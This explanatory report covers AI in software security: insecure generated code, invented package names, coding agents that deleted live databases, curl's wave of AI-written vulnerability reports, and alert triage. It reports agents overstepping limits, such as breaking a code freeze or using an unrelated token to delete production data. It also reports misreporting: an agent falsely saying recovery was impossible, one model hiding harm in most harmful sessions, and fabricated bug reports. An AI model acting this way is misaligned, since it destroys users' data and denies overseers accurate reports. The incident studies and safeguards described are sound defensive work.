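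The share of code that worked changed by about three points at most. For three of the models, this is a large gain from a single sentence, and it means that many of the original failures were not due to a lack of ability. But more than half of the tasks still ended in failure, and the models still almost never protected private information. (Some of the researchers work for the team that makes Qwen, which scored in the middle of the field.)

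In BaxBench, a general reminder to write secure code clearly helped the three reasoning models that Vero and colleagues examined, but not the others. When the researchers listed every flaw that each program might have, the models produced the most secure code, but fewer programs worked. A developer who could write such a list would also need the model's help less.

### Scanners and second reviewers

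A developer can also run a scanner and give its findings to the model to fix, but the scanner misses some flaws. With the error rates in *A.S.E 2.0*, a scan of 100 insecure programs would flag 60, so 40 would remain insecure even if the model fixed every flagged program. The scanner would also flag 27 of every 100 programs that had withstood the attacks, and the model might change sound code in response. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites work by Yan and colleagues in which repairs guided by such tools were inconsistent and sometimes introduced new problems.

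Attacking the code gives the model better feedback, because the model receives an input that has been shown to break the program. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), a system called FALCON attacks an agent's changes, checks that the attack worked and returns the result to the agent for another attempt, up to five times. This raised the share of secure code in every combination reported, with little loss of function. FALCON takes more computing than a scan, and it can only find flaws that the attacking model tests for.

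In the test by Wu, Ge and colleagues, at least one of the six models wrote working and secure code for 44.0% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. No model did so for the other 56%. A developer with six working answers would still have to pick the secure one. A second model might catch security flaws that the first one missed, but the researchers didn't test models as reviewers.

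Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in insecure code the agents had just written, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A separate review step looks worthwhile, then, even when the same model does it. The test covered only code with a known flaw, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the agents would raise about sound code.

Someone still has to decide which changes to accept, and developers tend to overrate the security of AI-written code. Haynes estimates that reading all 156 working changes from Fable 5.1 would cost $7,800, at half an hour each and $100 an hour, compared with $672 for generating them. A reviewer would have to read them all because the 67 secure ones look no different from the rest.

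### Packages that do not exist

Programmers usually install some of their code as ready-made packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A single command downloads a package by name. Models sometimes make up a name, and the command then usually fails with an error, which wastes a few minutes. But anyone can register an unused name, and if an attacker has registered the made-up one, the command installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation called this attack "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

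In *We Have a Package for You!* (USENIX Security, 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often language models invent the names of software packages. They generated 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript with 16 models, using questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and tasks based on popular packages. They collected package names from the installation commands in the answers and also asked each model which packages were needed. Of the 2.23 million names collected, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models, which were all versions of GPT, and 21.7% for open models.

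An attacker needs invented package names that models repeat. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared all ten times in 43% of cases, and never in 39%. An attacker could therefore find the persistent names by asking a model ordinary questions. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, so most were not typing errors. However, 81% of the names came from only one model, so most malicious packages published under these names would reach only that model's users.

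Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned were invented, about the same share as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open model, from DeepSeek, was in the same range. The comparison with 2024 is approximate, because Churilov took names from the code and installation commands rather than asking the models for a list. The study did not test agents that can look packages up.

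All five models invented the same 104 package names. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, which gave a rough test of whether attackers would use it. Apparently they didn't, since about 1% of the invented names became real packages in that time, both on and off the list. One of the 25 new packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

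At these rates, about 40,000 of every million package mentions would be invented. If every invented name came up equally often, one malicious package among Churilov's 2,282 names would account for about 18 of those mentions. The real number could be higher, because Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the other new packages. Such mentions are rare, but installing one malicious package can give an attacker control of the developer's computer.

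### Defences against invented names

Checking that a package exists does not catch a name that an attacker has already registered. It catches only unregistered names, which are harmless because the installation would fail anyway. *PackMonitor* (2026) stops a model from writing names missing from a registry while it generates its answer. Such methods have the same weakness unless someone has vetted the list of permitted names.

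Giving the model relevant package names before it answers reduces the number of packages it invents. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that this form of retrieval-augmented generation cut the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% in a group that included some very small models. Spracklen and colleagues achieved a larger reduction, from 16.1% to 2.7%, by training a DeepSeek model further on valid answers. But the share of programming problems it solved fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, which is too large a loss for most users.

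A company can also let its developers install only packages from an approved list. This stops a malicious package even if its name is real, unless someone approves it by mistake. Spracklen and colleagues consider such lists blunt and point out that they need constant updating. A less strict rule requires someone to check the age, publisher and download count of any package the team has not used before. The check takes a few minutes when a developer installs packages by hand, but an agent with permission to install packages can do so before anyone has read the name.

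## Coding agents that change live systems

A coding agent runs commands itself, so a developer may not have a chance to read a command and object before it runs. If the command deletes the wrong data, the developer may find out only afterwards.

### How an agent works

An agent combines a model with a program that carries out the model's replies. The program sends the model standing instructions, the user's task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file. The program performs the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model predicts the next action from everything so far. This loop continues until the model replies that it has finished or the loop reaches a step limit.

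A coding agent asked to fix a broken search page reads the code, plans a change, edits a line, runs the project's tests, reads the error message and edits again. This loop lets it correct many of its own mistakes. But if it wrongly assumes the database in the settings file is a test copy, that assumption can affect every later step.

An agent can also lose instructions when a long session forces the program to shorten the text the model reads. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built on OpenClaw that lost its user's instruction to only suggest deletions, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

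Many coding agents ask for approval before they run a command, but developers can switch this off. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who did so because the requests interrupted their work. Their computers also held credentials for the company's production systems, which customers depend on. Two of the agents deleted temporary tables from production databases. The developers intended to rebuild these tables, so the company lost nothing and did not treat the deletions as security incidents.

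### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with Replit. The service's agent writes and runs programs from plain-language descriptions. Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin had assumed the databases were separate.

By SaaStr's account, he declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times in capital letters to change nothing. The agent then deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When he questioned it, it replied that it had panicked at empty search results, according to Fortune (2025). It also wrongly told him that he could not restore the database. He recovered the data himself, though heise online reports that he lost about 100 hours of work.

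The agent's explanation that it panicked is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model writes an explanation of its behaviour in the same way as any other text. The agent clearly broke an explicit instruction, and it could do damage because it had direct access to live data. The freeze existed only as words in the chat, and SaaStr says that Replit had no way to enforce one.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and production, along with a planning-only mode for the agent. According to TechTarget, he also said the agent had lacked the right internal documentation, which may explain its false answer about recovery. Replit now gives each published app its own production database. According to Replit's documentation, an ordinary rollback still doesn't restore that database, so users have to follow a separate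 procedure.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the live system for Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending. According to The Decoder, four people told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed. The interruption affected one of two regions in mainland China.

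Employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them. The newspaper's story, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, reports that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, as would normally be required.

Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

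In both accounts, excessive permissions let the change go through. Amazon did not say in its published reply whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted it, but that does not show how likely an engineer would have been to choose such a drastic fix.

Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but GeekWire notes that, according to the Financial Times, Amazon had acknowledged a second incident. Both accounts could be accurate if that incident involved only an internal system, since Amazon had told the newspaper that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

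A separate dispute in March 2026 concerned four severe incidents in a week at Amazon's shop, one of which locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon is right, the engineer had a chance to reject the advice before acting on it.

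### DataTalks.Club, early 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a platform for data engineering courses. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help move another of his websites to AWS. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, describes a gradual plan that would have left the main web address until last. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude advised against putting both sites on the same infrastructure, but Grigorev thought separate set-ups were not worth the cost and trouble.

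The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates or destroys whole systems of servers, networks and databases. Terraform keeps a file recording what it manages, and its destroy command removes everything listed in that file. According to Fortune (2026), a set-up mistake on Grigorev's new laptop left the tool unable to distinguish what was live from what was safe to delete. The agent ran the destroy command to clear away duplicates, and deleted the live site, its database and the snapshots he had counted on as backups.

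When Grigorev asked where his database was, the agent told him it was gone, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Amazon's support staff later helped him recover it. Grigorev teaches Terraform, so inexperience is a poor explanation for the loss. The agent failed to check what the command covered, but it had earlier given good advice that would probably have kept the course data out of reach if he had followed it.

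### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April, its founder, Jer Crane, had the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

- The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.
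- It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account.
- It sent one request, which deleted the production database and made the backups unavailable. This took nine seconds.
- Asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands.

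Crane was monitoring the agent at the time but could do nothing, according to the accountancy body ICAEW. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

Crane blames Railway more than the model. He says Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations and that it stored backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Narrower tokens existed, such as ones limited to a single project, but the company admits it wasn't obvious which to choose. Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, though they did not help Crane that weekend. Customers who deleted a volume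 on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

### How often this happens

Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and checked them against more detailed sources. They corrected 76 and found that two conflicted with their sources. One of the two had a headline saying that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

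They kept 199 incidents in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm or let an attack succeed. These include demonstrations by security researchers and tests by AI companies. Of the 72 that caused harm in real use, 62 had no attacker. Data loss was the most common result (32 cases). The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and having powers that nobody checked (21).

Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, which is about a sevenfold increase in the monthly rate. Daily use of agents in Stack Overflow's surveys grew by a factor of 2.6 over roughly the same period. The rise in incidents doesn't show that agents have become more dangerous, because people may be quicker to report such accidents now that earlier ones have drawn a lot of attention. The count also leaves out harmless near misses like the deleted temporary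 tables. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases without an attacker, but Cyera sells data security products and benefits from a high number.

Measuring how often agents cause incidents in production would require counting the changes they make and comparing them with similar changes made by people. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its published reply gives no figures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that benchmark results, good or bad, do not establish a rate of incidents in production.

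Agents often do more than the task requires in benchmarks. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file management tasks. Most such changes would cause only minor trouble. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code never exceeded its task when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents that ask before continuing exceeded their task substantially less often in this benchmark.

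### Rebuilding the incidents

Wang and colleagues also tested why such incidents happen. They rebuilt 96 of them as 108 offline simulations with invented data. Nearly all the simulations had two versions, which differed only in whether they contained the hazard given as the cause in the original report. In the Replit simulation, running the project's tests wiped the production database in the version with the hazard and a temporary database in the version without it.

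Five recent models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of sessions without it. The higher rates come only from sessions that contained the hazard, so they don't measure how often the models cause harm in ordinary work. In the Replit simulation, the models deleted the live records about half the time. This supports the claim that the shared database was dangerous, although the original agent may have deleted the data in another way.

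Differences between the simulations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on a subset, compared with 15% to 35% for the others.

Commercial products caused harm about as often as the simple agent the researchers built. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each ran ten of the simulations three times, and each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions. With the same two models, the simple agent caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions. Both products asked for permission during the Replit code freeze. All of the products' harmful sessions came from one other simulation, which both failed every time. They copied files that were just placeholders for photos stored in iCloud, then deleted the originals. The placeholders had passed the check the user asked for.

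The researchers could not reproduce the cloud versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions. The public reports leave out most of what happened before the harmful command, so the exact causes of those two incidents remain uncertain.

In simulations where the models usually failed, repeating the rule in the user's message did little to help, and harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions. Adding a warning that named the hazard and its consequence after each result worked better. It cut harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though another model still failed in 62% of sessions. Only someone who knows about the hazard can write such a warning, and Lemkin did not know about the one he faced.

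A team also cannot rely on the agent to report an accident. Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

### Safeguards outside the model

Engineers used most of the following safeguards long before agents existed, because people also delete databases by mistake. The table gives a judgement of how each safeguard would have affected the four incidents.

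| Safeguard | Replit | Kiro | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | Prevented the loss of live data | Little help: the engineers meant to change a live system | Little help, but separate set-ups for the two sites would probably have prevented it | Not enough: the token reached both |
| Narrow permissions | Prevented it | Probably prevented it | Prevented it, if the agent could not delete databases | Prevented it |
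| A person's approval before deletion | Probably prevented it | Probably prevented it | Uncertain: the command looked like a clean-up | Probably prevented it: nobody had asked for a deletion |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | Faster recovery | Little help: no reported data loss | Faster recovery | Recovery without the lost weekend |
| A delay before deletion is final | Easy to undo | Possibly a shorter interruption | Easy to undo | Easy to undo |

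Narrow permissions are the safeguard that helps in the most cases, because they work regardless of the agent's reasoning. An agent that holds only a key for web addresses cannot delete a database. However, it is hard to find every key the agent can reach, including old ones in forgotten files. Settings also need checking, because they can direct a command to the wrong database. Prisma, which makes database software, describes a request to add one field that ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed at the production database. When Prisma's tool blocks a risky command, the error message includes the option that overrides the block, and an agent trying to finish its task may use it.

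Approval therefore has to come from a person, through a channel the agent can't operate. In the simulations with this safeguard, none of the five models caused harm. However, the simulated user approved only actions that the task required. Real people get tired of approving requests and start to approve them without checking. GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks with approvals, compared with 94 of 234 with no safeguard. Requiring approval only for commands that nobody can reverse would interrupt the user less often.

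A backup helps only if it is recent and the agent's credentials cannot delete it. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data. A team can find such gaps beforehand by restoring a backup to an empty system and checking what is missing.

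Staged release limits the damage from mistakes that nobody catches in advance. A team applies a change to a small share of its servers, such as 1%, watches for errors and then extends it to the rest. This might have contained the incident in Amazon's shop, where the company said its systems let one engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Staged release would not have saved Crane's bookings, because all of his customers relied on the same database.

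## Finding, reporting and fixing security flaws

People also use models to search existing code for vulnerabilities. Someone who thinks they have found one usually reports it to the developers who maintain the program, and they decide whether it is real. A wrong report wastes their time, but a wrong fix can be worse because it leaves users exposed while people believe the problem is solved.

curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has an unusually detailed public record of such reports. Many other products contain it, including phones, cars and televisions, and it has perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the reports it receives.

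### From a claim to a public notice

Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how the curl project handled a security report at the time. The reporter sent a claim privately through HackerOne, a website for security reports, and one of the seven members of curl's security team usually replied within an hour. The team examined the claim and ran any code that came with it to see whether the problem occurred. This took between a few hours and several days, and usually involved several people. Most reports did not describe a security problem.

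If the flaw was real, the team and the reporter agreed on its severity and wrote a first patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. curl uses four levels of severity, from low to critical, based on how hard the flaw is to trigger, how common the necessary settings are and what damage an attacker could do. The team then wrote a public notice listing the affected versions and gave the flaw a CVE number, which everyone can use to refer to it. It normally published the notice on the day it released the corrected version, which users must install to be protected from the flaw.

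The hardest decision is often whether a bug is a vulnerability. In 2022 a reporter showed that a server could make curl run in a pointless loop by closing a connection at the wrong moment. The loop could go on forever if the user had set no time limit, but a server can also keep such a user waiting forever by sending nothing. Stenberg concluded that the loop was an annoying bug that put almost nobody at risk, and the reporter disagreed.

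### Why a false report is expensive

For years, most bad reports were easy to recognise. By about the start of 2024, curl had received 415 reports through its reward programme. Of these, 64 described real vulnerabilities and 77 described ordinary bugs or something similar. The team could usually dismiss the rest quickly.

A report from December 2023 took longer. It described a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory reserved for it. The report was in good English and included details and a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw, then asked the reporter where it was. The reporter gave several fabricated answers, and Stenberg closed the case that afternoon.

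Another report, in May 2025, described a supposed new attack on HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. According to Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), it came with a demonstration and the output of a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. The function identified as flawed did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

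Such a report takes one prompt and a few minutes to write, but to refute it, the team has to read the code closely enough to be sure that the flaw isn't there. They can't skip this step, because a real flaw could affect billions of devices. Before language models, length and detail suggested that somebody had put work into a report, which gave the team a rough way to decide what to take seriously, but a model can now produce both with little effort.

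Rewards made the problem worse because senders lost almost nothing when a report was wrong. curl's programme paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. If one careless report in 100 earned $500, the sender would earn an average of $5 per report.

The cost to the developers is easy to work out:

hours per real flaw = hours per report ÷ share of reports confirmed

Suppose each report takes three hours to assess. If 15% are real, the team spends 3 ÷ 0.15 = 20 hours for each real flaw. If 5% are real, it spends 60 hours. In his February 2026 talk, Stenberg estimated that only one report in 20 or 30 was now real. At one in 30, the team would spend 90 hours for each real flaw.

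Companies that scan their own code face similar costs. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing the findings at half an hour each cost $128,000, not including fixes, which is about 400 times as much as the scan.

### The end of curl's rewards

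The programme began in April 2019 and worked well for years. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and over 15% of reports were real. From 2025, that share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed fabricated AI reports, people whom AI had misled in ways that weren't obvious, and people who argued that their findings were important but didn't help fix anything.

The team tried several remedies. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg rejected the idea of charging a fee for each report, partly because it would discourage people with real findings. On 31 January 2026, curl ended the rewards.

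Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem. However, according to HackerOne's figures, reports to comparable programmes, such as those of Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year. Those programmes also paid rewards, so money alone cannot explain why curl suffered more. Stenberg said the exact reason was still unclear.

It is also hard to tell how much ending the rewards helped. In early February, Stenberg saw little difference. Later he reported a large drop, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which may have discouraged some people. Curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. The number of reports then rose higher than ever, and most were good.

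Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16% in April, and the share of ordinary bugs much higher than before. When he asked other open source projects, people from more than two dozen, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Ruby, described the same trend. The poll was informal, but a change across so many projects is more likely to come from better AI tools than from curl's decision about money.

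Some AI tools were useful even when the fabricated reports were at their worst. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 13 December 2025 that people using AI had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was about to announce. He told his February audience that such tools had helped him find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed, but that a capable person still had to decide which findings were real and important.

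### Too many real flaws

By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). The table combines these approximate rates with an assumed three hours per report.

| Period | Reports a week | Share confirmed | Hours of assessment a week | Hours per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 1.5 | About 15% | About 5 | About 20 |
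| 2025 | About 3.5 | Below 5% | About 11 | Over 60 |
| Spring 2026 | About 7 | About 15% | About 21 | About 20 |

The time spent assessing reports for each real flaw found fell back to its old level, but the weekly total doubled. Each real flaw also needed a patch and a public notice, and by then there was about one a week, compared with about one every five weeks in the other two periods. Three hours may be too low for 2026, because Stenberg says good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. In May he was spending almost all his working time on reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours.

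In June, curl released fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. One of them had been in the code since March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. All 18 were of low or medium severity.

The team then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg called this possibly its best decision in a long while. The developers rested and caught up on other work, and no emergency came up. He thought it unlikely that attackers had gained from the pause, but he could not yet say for certain.

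On 15 September, Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, reported the first high-severity flaw since 2023, found with the company's new scanning service. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. That release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. A team that had given up on AI reports in 2025 might have missed this flaw.

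The following week was worse, with about ten new reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. At three hours each, a day's reports would take about 30 hours to assess. In response, the team made all reports of low and medium severity public from 26 October. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that outsiders can now help to judge the reports and check the fixes. Attackers also learn of these flaws slightly earlier, so reports of high or critical severity stay private.

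### Proof by reproduction

Fabricated reports had almost disappeared by then. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) says that all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent, and that they were typically accurate but far too long. Many came with a good reproducer, a script or small program that triggers the flaw. Preparing one used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a flaw, but now takes a prompt or two.

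A reproducer shifts work from the developers to the reporter. The developers can run it and see what happens instead of searching the code for a flaw that may not exist. They have to run it themselves because a model can write convincing debugger output for a crash that never happened, as the fake HTTP/3 report shows. A careful reporter can also have a coding agent run the reproducer before sending a report, and drop the claims that fail. The same script can later test the patch.

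A working reproducer proves that the program does something unexpected, but leaves open whether this endangers anybody. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl a batch of 45 supposed vulnerabilities, which curl had asked for. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
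| No bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. At three hours each, the batch would take 135 hours to assess, or 27 hours per vulnerability. If ordinary bugs count too, the average falls to about 3.3 hours per problem. This second figure overstates the value of the reports, because many of these bugs were theoretical and no user had ever run into them. In October, Stenberg had complained that models find strange combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, and that both the models and the people running them treat every oddity as a vulnerability.

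The 11% is not directly comparable with the 15% from spring, because curl had meanwhile raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. Some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. The team also finds it hard to tell vulnerabilities from other bugs. In his weekly letter of 18 April 2026, Stenberg describes a report that he first confirmed as a vulnerability and then reclassified as a bug. To catch such mistakes, the team now invites the public to challenge its verdicts, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026).

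Other AI-assisted reviews produced similar results. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. By Stenberg's weekly letter of 12 June 2026, the team had confirmed one as a vulnerability, but it may not have finished assessing the others.

### Flaws that a scan misses

A scan can also produce false negatives. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool showed an empty list. The security company Aisle then ran its own system, and by the next day curl had received 29 reports from Aisle. Six of them became published vulnerabilities, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026).

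Fort works for Aisle, which benefits from the comparison. But Stenberg's posts support the main point, and the high-severity flaw turned up three weeks later. An empty list therefore means only that one tool, with its current model and settings, has stopped finding problems.

Aisle has found more published vulnerabilities in curl than any other group, with 35 in about a year. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) attributes this to accurate findings backed by skilled people. Aisle's staff have also written dozens of changes to curl's code, which spares the maintainers some of the work that reports usually create.

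### Patches that do not fix the flaw

A model that finds a flaw can usually suggest a patch. Suppose a program reserves space for a name of 100 characters, and a longer name overwrites the data stored next to that space. A reproducer, which is a test that triggers the flaw, sends a name of 200 characters, and the program crashes.

One bad patch stops the program from reporting the crash but lets it keep overwriting memory. Another rejects names longer than 150 characters, so the reproducer no longer works, but a 120-character name still causes damage. A third rejects names longer than 50 characters, which is safe but locks out people with long names. A correct patch compares the name's length with the space available everywhere the program copies a name, because fixing one copy of the faulty code leaves the flaw open in any other copy.

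Running the reproducer again would catch at most the first of these mistakes. The developers also need to run the program's ordinary tests, try other inputs close to the limit and search for similar code. People make incomplete fixes as well. Stenberg notes that whenever the curl project announces vulnerabilities, researchers immediately use AI to look for omissions in the fixes and for similar mistakes elsewhere.

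His opinion of AI-written patches has improved somewhat. In February 2026 he said they were never good. In November, a few of the patches from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a developer had to work through the long report and write the fix. The worst suggestion would have replaced correct code with code containing the same flaw that the report described.

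DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automatic repair on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched open source programs for flaws and patched them without human help. Together, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, or about 80%. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11.

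These are good results for 2025 systems, but the totals combine all seven teams, so a single system may have done worse. The organisers also knew where the planted flaws were and could prepare tests for them. Developers who receive a report about an unknown flaw have no such tests, so a patch can pass the program's ordinary tests and still be insecure, as happened with much of the new code in Endor Labs' benchmark.

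According to Stenberg, the curl team spends most of its time on a security report understanding it and deciding whether the flaw matters. The fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw, so even a perfect patch would save relatively little time. Stenberg still asks reporters to include a patch, because even an imperfect one helps the team understand the problem.

A patch from someone who does not understand it can create more work. In October, Stenberg reported a steep rise in AI-assisted proposed changes to curl. Some were poor and came with long explanations that the senders had apparently not written. He suspected that some contributors did not understand what their agents had produced. curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.

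## Sorting security alerts and advising during an attack

A patch protects only the organisations that install it, and attackers can also get in with a stolen password. Security operations centres watch for signs of a break-in, using software that raises an alert when activity matches a detection rule. For example, a rule may flag an account that logs in from London and then from Singapore an hour later. An intruder may have the password, or the employee may be using software that hides their location.

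An analyst has to find out whether an alert signals a real attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes this first stage of triage, in which the analyst either closes the alert or passes it to a colleague for deeper investigation. A closed alert may get no further review. If the attack is real, the team contains it, perhaps by locking the account or disconnecting a computer.

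A model can summarize an alert, judge whether it is real, look up published reports about similar attacks and propose a response. So far, analysts have mostly used models for the easier parts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common topics were understanding commands (31%) and writing or editing text (22%). For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners, most of whom wanted a model to assist with triage rather than automate it. But the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said the company already used a model to triage alerts about logins from two distant places.

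### Ten attacks in 10,000 alerts

Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks, and that a centre receives this many every day. Its tool catches 95% of the real ones and correctly clears 99% of the rest. On an average day, it sorts them like this:

| | Real attacks | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to an analyst | 9.5 | 99.9 | about 109 |
| Cleared | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | about 9,891 |

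Only about 9% of the alerts that reach an analyst are real, and the tool misses one attack every two days. It is still very useful. At ten minutes each, checking all 10,000 alerts would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts, while checking the 109 that the tool passes on takes about 18 hours. Without the tool, most teams would have to leave most alerts unread.

If the tool clears 99.5% of harmless events instead of 99%, analysts get about 59 alerts a day, of which 16% are real, but the tool misses just as many attacks. If it catches 99% of attacks instead of 95%, it misses only one every ten days, but the analysts' workload hardly changes. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed attacks, so a tool that cleared every event would be 99.9% accurate even though it missed every attack.

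### Closing alerts or ranking them

The tool in the example could rank the alerts and leave them all in the queue, or close the ones it clears. If it ranks them, an analyst who finishes the first 109 can keep reading, and may find the missed attack if the tool placed it fairly high. Checking 100 randomly chosen cleared alerts a day would help much less, because an analyst would find a missed attack only about once every 200 days. If the tool closes the alerts itself, the team will probably learn of the attack only when the intruder triggers another alert or does visible damage.

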